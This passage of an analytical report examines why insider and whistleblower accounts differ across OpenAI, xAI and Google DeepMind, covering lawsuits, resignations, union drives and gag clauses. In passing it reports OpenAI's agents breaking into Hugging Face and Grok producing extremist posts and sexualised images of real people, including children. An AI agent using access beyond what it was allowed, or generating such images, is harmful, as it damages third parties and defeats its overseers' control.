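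The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so that accusation remains unproven, but the memo and the sworn testimony are still usable as evidence.

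Musk also had a rival company, xAI, to promote, and OpenAI had countersued, claiming he was trying to slow it down. The trial did produce one fact about xAI. Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's side asked whether xAI had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train Grok.

### The nonprofit's restructuring

OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped investors' returns at 100 times their money. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation. In May 2025 it decided instead to keep the business under the nonprofit's control, and it completed a revised version of the plan in October. Because state attorneys general oversee charities, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

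When most companies reorganise, only their investors and lawyers follow the process, but OpenAI's plan to reorganise gave critics a deadline and officials to persuade. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit against the conversion. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he had known about the company's exit agreements.

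The attorneys general let the restructuring proceed on published conditions. Under one of them, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board keeps the power to halt the release of a model. This may be the most practical result of the six channels, because outsiders who know about this power can ask whether the committee looked at a released model that later proves dangerous.

### Books and magazine investigations

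Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked at OpenAI or were close to it, according to Big Think. The Atlantic ran an article adapted from the book, based on accounts from more than 90 current and former employees. It reported both the breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules and Sutskever's statement to directors that he didn't want Altman to have a "finger on the button for AGI".

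The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman shortly before the 2026 trial. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says he and his co-writer, Andrew Marantz, spent a year and a half on it. That is three years of combined work on one company and its chief executive. Few editors would pay for the same effort on Z.ai, which most of their readers have never heard of.

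Investigations on this scale are good evidence because the reporters can check one person's memory against many others'. They are less useful for comparing safety cultures because they keep returning to Altman's character. Character does matter to safety when a chief executive misleads his board about a safety process, but a reader could learn a lot about Altman's personal conflicts from this coverage without learning how long OpenAI spends testing a model.

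### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that its "culture is broken". He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures get bigger as the systems get more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

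Robinson's main example was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already made public. His new evidence was about the staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe, and that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes. The first claim suits a matched comparison because a researcher could check staff biographies at all eight developers.

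OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That same week, it had shelved a model launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He had hired a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

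Much of the essay concerns the whole industry. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote about running dangerous operations safely. The essay is recorded as an OpenAI story because he worked there, and he couldn't report whether Anthropic or Google employs more nuclear engineers. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" when he quit. Someone who has worked at both is better placed to compare them, but his accusation is too general to rank them.

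Robinson's departure also shows how quickly one account can lead to many, with nine pieces, including Robinson's own essay, appearing in less than a week. Business Insider broke the news, and TechCrunch and Bloomberg covered the essay. Deccan Chronicle then republished Bloomberg's report as *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The Next Web ran Constantin's article, and Bot Mutiny, which couldn't access the essay, based its article on TechCrunch's quotations. By 8 October, Ezra Klein had interviewed Robinson for The New York Times, and Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) had commented on the interview.

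### How the record feeds itself

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is a website that gathers much of the earlier material. Two American watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched it on 18 June 2025. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had spent about a year collecting public information on OpenAI, according to *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, and the result was more than 50 pages long. It proposes reforms and covers four areas of concern: the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest.

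The Tech Oversight Project's launch announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), reports over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Most of these sources are second-hand for a reader. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, lists legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and notes that much of the information was already public.

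The compilers said they had received no money or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor, but they were still campaigners. Their announcement accuses Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members" and calls for OpenAI to keep its cap on profits. Their archive is also limited by design to "documented concerns", so it leaves out whatever went well. The Files are very useful for finding original sources, but a poor basis for judging how OpenAI usually behaves.

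Sutskever's remark about the button, made to three directors in 2023, shows how the archive fits into the cycle. The Atlantic published it on 15 May 2025, Slashdot passed it on, the Files reprinted it in June, and two days later Nolan included it in a news story about the Files. A search now finds at least four items that all come from one conversation. Merging duplicates, which any count requires, corrects for this.

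Some retellings add information. The Atlantic reported in 2025 that Murati had told staff she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. A year later, jurors watched her answer questions under oath about his honesty. It makes sense to count such a concern once and keep the best version, which may not be the earliest.

Merging can't correct for a second kind of feedback, in which one disclosure makes another more likely. The board crisis gave reporters people to call and gave Musk's lawyers witnesses, since Toner, Murati and Sutskever all testified in 2026. Each public resignation makes the next one easier to imagine, and Robinson acknowledged that quitting OpenAI with an announcement had become a cliché. Old stories also help new ones attract readers. When the researcher Suchir Balaji went public in October 2024 with a complaint about copyright, Fortune's article also recounted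 the board's quarrel with Altman.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two identical companies each have 20 problems, one after another. Each problem has a 5% chance of becoming public until the first one does, and a 30% chance after that. If the first company's first problem becomes public, we should expect 1 + 19 × 0.30 = 6.7 public problems in total. If the second company's first ten problems stay hidden, we should expect only about 1.0 from its remaining ten. The gap comes from one early leak, since the companies behaved identically and were equally closed at the start. Removing duplicates wouldn't change the gap, because the problems are all separate.

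### Which causes would affect an average company?

Suppose OpenAI's conduct had been no better or worse than its rivals'. Most of the causes of its long record would have operated anyway.

| Cause | Specific to OpenAI? | Would it lengthen the record of a company with average conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Founding promises as a nonprofit | Largely | Yes. Ordinary commercial decisions look like betrayals |
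| Restructuring a charity | Yes | Yes. The attorneys general would review it regardless |
| A co-founder who sued | Yes | Mostly. Musk had the money and a rival company, but he needed a claim that could reach trial |
| The 2023 leadership crisis | Yes | Partly. Complaints about Altman helped to cause it, but the publicity then exposed other matters |
| Fame | No | Yes. One account becomes many stories, and long investigations find a publisher |
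| Very fast growth | No | Yes. Newcomers clash with early staff at many start-ups |

The leadership crisis is the hardest to classify. Several senior people, on different occasions, thought Altman untrustworthy, and a well-run company would probably not have reached that point. But the crisis also required a board that could fire him. OpenAI's directors answered to a charitable mission and didn't need shareholders' approval. Where a founder controls the votes, directors with the same worries might resign quietly or say nothing, and the public would never find out. So OpenAI's record is longer partly because its directors had the power to remove its chief executive and tried to use it.

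Finke and Casper found nearly as many stories about Google as about OpenAI, so the broken promises, the lawsuit and the board crisis explain the gap in insider accounts between the two companies better than fame does. Fame probably matters a great deal to the gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Does OpenAI deserve the scrutiny?

There is a good argument that OpenAI deserves the extra scrutiny. Platformer observed that ChatGPT gave both schoolchildren and state propagandists access to generative AI, and Goldman pointed out that Microsoft's AI products and countless start-ups depend on OpenAI's models. Reporters have limited time and should use it where a failure would do the most damage. OpenAI also asked for special trust. In 2019 it described itself as "committed—legally and personally" to its mission, and checking whether a company has kept such a promise is a normal part of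 journalism.

So much is known about OpenAI partly because of its own conduct, not only because it is famous. Reporters could write about its exit agreements only because it had used them. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, which led to California's lawsuit in November 2026. Some of what is known about its agents' misbehaviour comes from the company's own incident reports.

I find the argument most persuasive when it rests on what the witnesses said rather than how many there were. Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Altman's judgement in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left in 2020 and helped found Anthropic, described his tactics as "gaslighting", according to Hao's book. Murati complained of chaos in 2022, the board acted in 2023, and Leike and Robinson later made similar complaints about haste. Some of these people knew each other and some became competitors, so they aren't fully independent.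 But Murati wrote her memo before the publicity began, so publicity can explain only why we have the memo, not its contents.

So the argument supports scrutinizing OpenAI closely and believing that its better-documented faults are real. It doesn't establish that other companies have fewer faults, because it gives no information about what equal scrutiny of them would find. A chief technology officer at another developer may have written a memo like Murati's that no lawsuit has made public.

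The reasons for scrutinizing OpenAI also apply to other developers. The Files say that "the companies leading the race to AGI" must meet exceptionally high standards, and those companies include Google and Anthropic. Other developers also made founding promises. When OpenAI tried to loosen its obligations to the public, it faced two attorneys general, a federal lawsuit, a brief from twelve former employees and a 50-page archive. Converting a charity is a bigger step than dropping benefit-corporation status, as xAI did, and deserved more attention, but xAI's change got none for more than a year.

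## Find out why xAI produced few insider accounts until 2026

xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status almost unnoticed, but nobody could miss its chatbot's failures. Grok posts replies on X, so the public saw directly when it praised Hitler in July 2025 and when it produced sexualised images of real people that winter. Outsiders knew much less about the decisions behind those failures, such as who had chosen the settings, what testing had come first and whether any employee had objected.

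### What outsiders could see

When xAI did explain a failure, outsiders could not check whether the explanation was accurate. In February 2025, Grok blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company's chief engineer publicly blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI.

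The extremist posts of July 2025 were even harder to explain from outside. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) linked them to the chatbot's instructions. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said the bigger question was whether users had provoked the posts or the instructions had been flawed all along. A safety report might have helped answer that question, but xAI released Grok 4 that month without one.

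According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025. By January there was a global backlash. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans and that xAI stopped non-paying users from making or editing images. PPC Land quotes an apology that Grok generated for a sexualised image of two young girls, and notes that xAI's leaders made no similar statement. Grok's apology is not evidence about xAI's decisions, because a chatbot can produce an apology without any information about what its makers discussed.

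Outsiders did have one good document, the part of Grok's standing instructions that xAI published. Virginia's lawyers quote a line from it telling Grok to "assume good intent". The document is better evidence than most leaks because its authenticity isn't in doubt, but it doesn't show who wrote the line or whether anyone warned against it.

### What workers disclosed before the lawsuit

The Project Skippy leak of July 2025 was about the privacy of xAI's own staff, whom the company had asked to record their faces. It makes sense that something like this would leak before a dispute about dangerous outputs. More than 200 employees received the request. If each had a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk was about 87%. At the same rate, a safety dispute known to three people would have a 3% chance of leaking, or 27% if each of them were ten times as likely to talk.

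Business Insider published a much larger investigation that September, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025). Twelve of them said they saw large amounts of explicit material while training Grok, including requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The company had built "sexy" and "unhinged" modes into the chatbot.

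Some xAI workers spoke out before 2026. More than twice as many people spoke to Business Insider as signed the "right to warn" letter, but testimony about how managers had responded to warnings remained scarce.

In early 2026 The Washington Post reported on xAI using documents and statements from half a dozen former employees, according to Heise's *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated*. In spring 2025 xAI had asked members of its human data team, who shaped Grok's responses, to sign a waiver covering "sensitive, violent, sexual, and/or other offensive or disturbing content", as quoted by The Independent. The team soon received sexual recordings, including conversations between Tesla occupants and the car's chatbot. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* also says Musk promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", in meeting after meeting.

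ForkLog, summarising the same investigation, adds that X's safety team repeatedly warned management that AI tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities. The dates of those warnings matter because one from before the December launch would mean that management knew the risk and went ahead, while one from January would show only that staff had noticed the scandal too.

In February 2026, two former xAI employees spoke anonymously to The Verge as senior staff were leaving. One called safety a "dead org", and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The second also said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported that Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to "improve speed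 of execution".

"Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration. The Washington Post's sources counted two or three people at xAI working to prevent serious harm. Herald Corp relays a report that the safety team had about six members in late 2025 and has shrunk since. It also reports that some engineers left after xAI assigned them to a sexualised avatar called "Ani". Musk responded that "everyone's job is safety", which MEXC used as the title of its article, *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He may believe this, but it's compatible with the complaint that xAI had no functioning safety team. The articles in Futurism, The Decoder and MEXC all rely on The Verge's two sources, so they should count as two accounts at most.

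### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, giving the public a named accuser and a specific dismissal to investigate. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary, lists the case number as 26CV495445. Kim had joined xAI's post-training team, which shapes how a trained model behaves, in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok.

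All the claims below about his treatment are allegations. Kim says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination* lists misinformation, bias, dangerous outputs and bioterrorism among his concerns. He made the complaints between joining in 2024 and losing his job in September 2025.

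Kim's supervisor was xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes Kim's central claim that Musk expected xAI to have appropriate safety testing, but Ba flouted those directives and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim wanted. Kim says Ba then abruptly fired him just before he was due to give xAI's leaders a presentation on AI safety.

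If Kim is right, the main obstacle to safety work at xAI was Ba, the executive in charge of it. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba led the company's research and safety efforts until he announced his departure in February 2026, thanking Musk.

Kim's description of Musk is hard to reconcile with what The Verge's anonymous source said. Both could be right, since someone can want a chatbot that flirts and swears and also want it tested to see whether it helps with bioweapons. Kim may also have a tactical reason to put Musk on his side, because xAI will find it harder to defend a firing that went against its owner's wishes. If Musk did issue safety directives, some of them are probably in writing, and the lawsuit could make them public.

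Kim says xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. California protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, which probably explains the wording. Under that law, Kim could win without proving that Grok was dangerous, or lose even if it was.

He has interests of his own. He wants money and the return of forfeited equity, and he sued three days before SpaceX was due to go public. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, had announced him as its president. This is a good reason to look for documents, though it doesn't make his account false. He left before December 2025, so he can't be a direct witness to the decision to open the image tools to everyone.

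xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, described the case in mid-October without mentioning any ruling, so a court has apparently not yet tested the claims.

### Testimony in New York

Kim told more of his story to the New York City Council that month. The council had called a hearing on AI safety for 5 October. Stan (2026) reported in *These firms owe it to the public* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear, but the council had to subpoena xAI. In *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Chen (2026) named three whistleblowers due to speak, one each from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. xAI missed the hearing and sent a witness to a second one on 16 October.

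Kim testified there that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees (1.5%) had worked on safety training during his time at the company, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The Washington Post's sources gave a similar number, although Kim could have been one of them. Kang reports that Kim also alleged that the company had pressured him to bypass safety features and that his boss had called work on AI safety useless because AI "will kill us all anyway".

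xAI's witness was Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs. She testified under oath that she knew nothing about Kim's firing or his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed this was a lie. The lawsuit had been public for four months, so it would be surprising if Castillo Madrid had never heard of it, but that doesn't prove she lied. In any case, the hearing left the public without xAI's version of the dismissal.

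Menin also showed that Grok could make a sexualised image of her within seconds. This was a single test, but it didn't depend on anyone's memory or motives, and it took place nine months after the January backlash.

### Possible reasons for the earlier silence

The shortage of safety staff is the best-documented cause. Kim, The Washington Post's sources and the report relayed by Herald Corp all describe a team of about six people or fewer. With a team that small, few people would notice a skipped test and know why it mattered. A company can therefore reduce the number of safety complaints it receives by hiring almost nobody to work on safety. If that happened at xAI, the lack of insider accounts was partly caused by the same problem that outsiders were looking for.

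Some of the people best placed to object also left without explaining why. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names three safety leads who announced their departures on X in the weeks before the image scandal without giving reasons. The site is a weak source, but the posts would be easy to check. The three leads may have been unhappy about safety, or they may have had better offers.

xAI's youth is documented too, but it explains less than it seems to. The company registered in March 2023 and Business Insider published its 30 interviews two and a half years later. OpenAI was almost eight years old when its disputes began to reach the public in quantity. Measured from their founding dates, xAI's workers talked much sooner. Its small size should have reduced the number of potential sources, but Business Insider still found plenty of them.

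xAI staff may plausibly have kept quiet to protect their equity, though this is conjecture. Kim's demand for the return of his shares suggests that leaving xAI could be expensive. Staff who expected a public offering also had a good reason not to upset anyone before June 2026. Kim had less to lose by speaking because he had already lost the equity he is suing over.

There is less evidence about confidentiality terms. The waiver that The Washington Post described warned workers about disturbing material, which is different from forbidding them to discuss it. Technology companies routinely make staff sign confidentiality agreements, and xAI presumably does too. Whether its terms are stricter than Google's is unknown.

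xAI's lawsuit against a former engineer in August 2025 was about trade secrets, not about speaking to the press. The case could still frighten someone who was thinking of copying documents for a reporter. It can't have frightened everyone, since Business Insider published its interviews the following month.

The evidence also doesn't show that workers feared public retaliation from Musk. xAI did publicly blame a worker in February 2025, but the blame came from its chief engineer and concerned a mistake rather than a complaint. Musk's replies to the 2026 departures were dismissive but didn't single anyone out. Kim does allege retaliation, but by Ba and inside the company. Musk's reputation may well have kept people quiet, though nobody quoted here gave it as the reason.

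Reporters' interest in Musk may have played a part. The Independent summarised the allegations of early 2026 by saying the problem "came from the very top", and the evidence about "user active seconds" supports some of that emphasis. But a reporter looking for Musk's role in every decision could easily miss a dispute between an engineer and a little-known co-founder. Finke and Casper's low story count for xAI is consistent with thin coverage of the laboratory, but it doesn't show that anyone tried to talk and found no reporter willing to listen.

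### What SpaceX's ownership changed

Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was a private company and had to tell the public very little. SpaceX, listed since June 2026, must publish annual and quarterly reports, disclose certain major events promptly and describe the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if it misleads them.

These duties apply to SpaceX as a whole and mostly cover what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A failed safety test that could have been material for xAI alone could be too small to be material for a group that also launches rockets. A listed company also generally doesn't have to report a damages claim worth less than 10% of its current assets, so SpaceX may never have to mention Kim's claim. Outsiders will probably learn more about xAI's finances and largest legal risks than about how its managers treat objections.

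Workers gained some protection. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a listed company and the subsidiaries in its consolidated accounts from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud. An xAI engineer can now use that law if they believe SpaceX has misled investors about Grok's safeguards, but generally not if they believe only that Grok is dangerous. Kim lost his job before the takeover and is relying on California law. A separate federal rule already prohibited all companies, listed or not, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting securities violations to the regulator.

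Lawsuits by state governments may reveal more than SpaceX's filings do. Virginia and Oregon sued over the images on 23 November 2026, naming SpaceX among the defendants. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Rankin notes that both suits draw heavily on investigative reporting, so an allegation that repeats a newspaper's source isn't a new insider account.

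New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint, which Willis covered in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026). The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to making illegal and non-consensual sexual images. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state's press release does not specify when they gave these warnings.

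If these cases survive early challenges, the states' lawyers will be able to demand internal emails and question xAI's managers under oath, much as Musk's lawyers did at OpenAI. This evidence could add dates and names to the warnings. It would also greatly increase the number of insider accounts of xAI, and a reader in 2027 might think the company's conduct had suddenly worsened, even though most of the new evidence was about 2025.

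## Separate Google DeepMind and Meta's AI units from their parent companies

xAI became part of a larger company only in 2026, but Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and Meta built its AI units inside a company that already ran Facebook and Instagram. Both parents' other businesses take up much of their press coverage, so someone who looks up whistleblowers at Google or Meta will find plenty of cases and learn little about how either company builds its frontier models.

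### The cases listed under Google DeepMind

The Google DeepMind entry in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists three recent cases in which a worker accused the company of mistreatment. Only one of the three workers was at DeepMind.

| Worker | Part of Google | Subject of the original complaint |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed AI engineer | DeepMind, London | Google's military AI work for Israel |
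| Victoria Woodall | UK sales | A manager's sexual remarks to clients |
| William Huesman | Google Cloud, US | A supervisor's alleged misconduct, including drunkenness at work |

None of these complaints concerns how Google trains, tests or releases Gemini, its main AI model.

Woodall worked for Google's British subsidiary, the respondent in the Employment Tribunal's *Ms V Woodall v Google UK Ltd* (2026). She was in its sales and agencies team, according to HRreview's *Google employee claims redundancy followed harassment report*. The tribunal accepted that her complaint was a protected disclosure, meaning legally protected whistleblowing. But it found no link between the complaint and the treatment she later objected to, according to HR Grapevine's *Google employee loses tribunal after alleging retaliation for reporting sexual comments* (2026). Huesman says in a Florida court filing that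 his supervisor blacklisted him after he spoke up, and that he resigned in February 2024 as a result. These claims are still only allegations.

There is a reasonable argument for listing all three. DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, and Google's code of conduct covers DeepMind's staff, so how Google handled a harassment complaint in sales is some evidence of how it would handle a complaint from a researcher. The evidence is weak, though, because the managers are different and a harassment complaint doesn't threaten to delay a product launch.

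The entry also summarises older conflicts between Google's managers and employees with ethical or scientific objections. The best known is probably Timnit Gebru's. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says that executives blocked publication of AI ethics research that her manager had approved, and that Google pushed her out. This happened in 2020, before Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind in 2023. Her case is about AI research at Google, but under managers who didn't run DeepMind at the time.

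### What DeepMind's staff have said in public

DeepMind's staff have spoken publicly a good deal, mostly about who uses their work. In 2024 nearly 200 of them signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. TIME, which saw the letter, described a dispute between the AI division, which had pledged never to work on military technology, and Google's Cloud business, which was selling DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries. In February 2025 Google removed the commitments in its AI principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.

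The engineer in the table objected to both that change and the work for Israel. NDTV, citing a Guardian report, says he handed out flyers in DeepMind's London office that asked colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?" Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* adds that he raised the matter on internal forums and by email. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, by the campaign group Foxglove, says he also helped to organise a petition. Google denies firing him for his opinions.

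In his claim, which became public in May 2026, he says that his protests amounted to whistleblowing and that Google discriminated against him for believing that people should not be complicit in war crimes. If he wins only on the discrimination ground, the ruling would show that Google punished him for a legally protected belief, but not that it suppressed a warning about a danger.

The most detailed account from inside DeepMind is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) by Alex Turner, a research scientist who spent the spring of 2026 trying to stop Google from giving the Pentagon its AI for "all lawful use". He argued that this phrase would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body. Google could have overruled the body but would have had to disclose this to its AI employees in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to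 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google would not sign such a deal. Google signed one in April without announcing it internally, and he found out from a group chat at 11:45 one night.

Turner is a campaigner telling his own side, and he leaves out what Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told him over lunch. But his essay is unusually useful because it follows one objection through the company step by step. He criticised the possible deal openly in a DeepMind discussion channel, where his message got more than 125 heart reactions. He says managers ignored him rather than punished him. He also credits Google with dropping out of a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

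Dean had left Google by August. Turner has since added a note welcoming the departure, but he acknowledges that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal, so it should not be counted as a protest resignation.

More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, and some DeepMind staff turned to a union. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed seeking recognition, according to Fortune (2026). Without knowing how many members there were, we can't tell what DeepMind's staff as a whole wanted.

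Google refused voluntary union recognition on 20 May but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November, the unions Unite and the Communication Workers Union asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 people in product-focused roles would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official accused management of treating the earlier talks as a "box-ticking exercise", but Google says it acted in good faith.

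The unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, so recognition wouldn't give staff a formal say over military contracts. It could still make internal disputes more visible, because a union official can talk to a reporter about DeepMind without risking a job there.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli governments. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager had refused to let her raise Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, at a team meeting. Liguori also says that when she shared news articles internally, Google deleted the ones containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. Turner had a much better experience with the internal channels. The two worked in different offices and used different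 words, so both accounts could be accurate.

Several overlapping news items report this wave of departures. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report about several workers who had left DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two researchers resigned in October. Both items presumably include Liguori. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) describes a separate case, a director who quit in June over the Pentagon contracts. This should count as a Google departure unless there is evidence that the director worked at DeepMind.

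### What limits accounts from DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban, and her case prompted British colleagues to check their own contracts. The Washington Post later examined one such contract and spoke to two employees. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

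Google then told its UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left. It has also removed the post-employment ban from new contracts, but existing contracts still contain it. This is an improvement, but later management could change its mind, and the assurance doesn't help current employees. Nobody outside Google knows how many people signed the clause.

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who argued that the clause worked even if no court would uphold it, because "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google had told the Future of Life Institute about its whistleblower protections, and Google scored 9 out of 10 for stating that such agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. An exception like that helps only workers who know about it and trust it.

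British law also offers some protection. A contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, even after the job ends. But the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it reveals a wrong listed in the law, such as a crime, a broken legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The conditions are generally stricter for going to a newspaper than for going to a regulator. A researcher who thought Google had tested Gemini too hastily might qualify on health and safety grounds, but couldn't be sure until a tribunal ruled.

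The odds also look discouraging. The campaign group WhistleblowersUK says fewer than 3% of whistleblowing claims succeed. Figures like this can mislead, because a worker who accepts a good settlement doesn't count as having won, but a researcher deciding whether to speak out may not know that.

Non-compete terms can delay criticism from departing staff. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff could not join a competitor for up to a year after leaving. Google says it uses such terms "selectively" to protect sensitive work, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, which also notes that California doesn't enforce them. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI as he left and joined Anthropic within two weeks. A DeepMind researcher of similar rank in London might still have depended on Google's goodwill a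 year later. A long notice period has a similar effect because the worker remains an employee until it ends.

Controls on publication can hide technical problems. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had become reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look bad compared with its rivals. Google had commercial reasons for the delay, and many companies publish no research at all. But DeepMind's papers used to be one of the main ways for outsiders to learn about weaknesses in its systems.

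English defamation law may make editors more cautious than they would be in the United States. In England, a newspaper that defends a story as true has to prove that it is, while an American public figure has to prove that the story was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. A company suing in England must show serious financial loss, which limits the threat. This effect on coverage is speculative, since no outlet is publicly known to have dropped a DeepMind story for this reason.

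A large parent can also deal with internal disagreements by moving people. Google is transferring DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team to its global affairs department, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access and independence. When OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders, the public learned about it from resignation posts. An unhappy researcher at Google can ask for a job elsewhere in the company, keep their equity, and never announce anything. There is no public data on how often this happens.

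### Why DeepMind's critics talk about contracts

OpenAI's former staff have mostly complained about haste, dishonesty and neglected safety work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori with researchers who have quit elsewhere because they fear AI may turn on humanity. But Liguori's resignation letter also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea", and the two DeepMind signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter were worried about AI risk in general. One of them had already left DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*.

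DeepMind's history explains more of the difference than military sales do, since OpenAI and xAI accepted similar Pentagon terms. Turner recalls that DeepMind's founders sold it in 2014 on the promise that its AI would never serve military purposes, and in 2018 the company signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Workers at both DeepMind and OpenAI have protested most loudly when they thought their employer had broken a founding promise.

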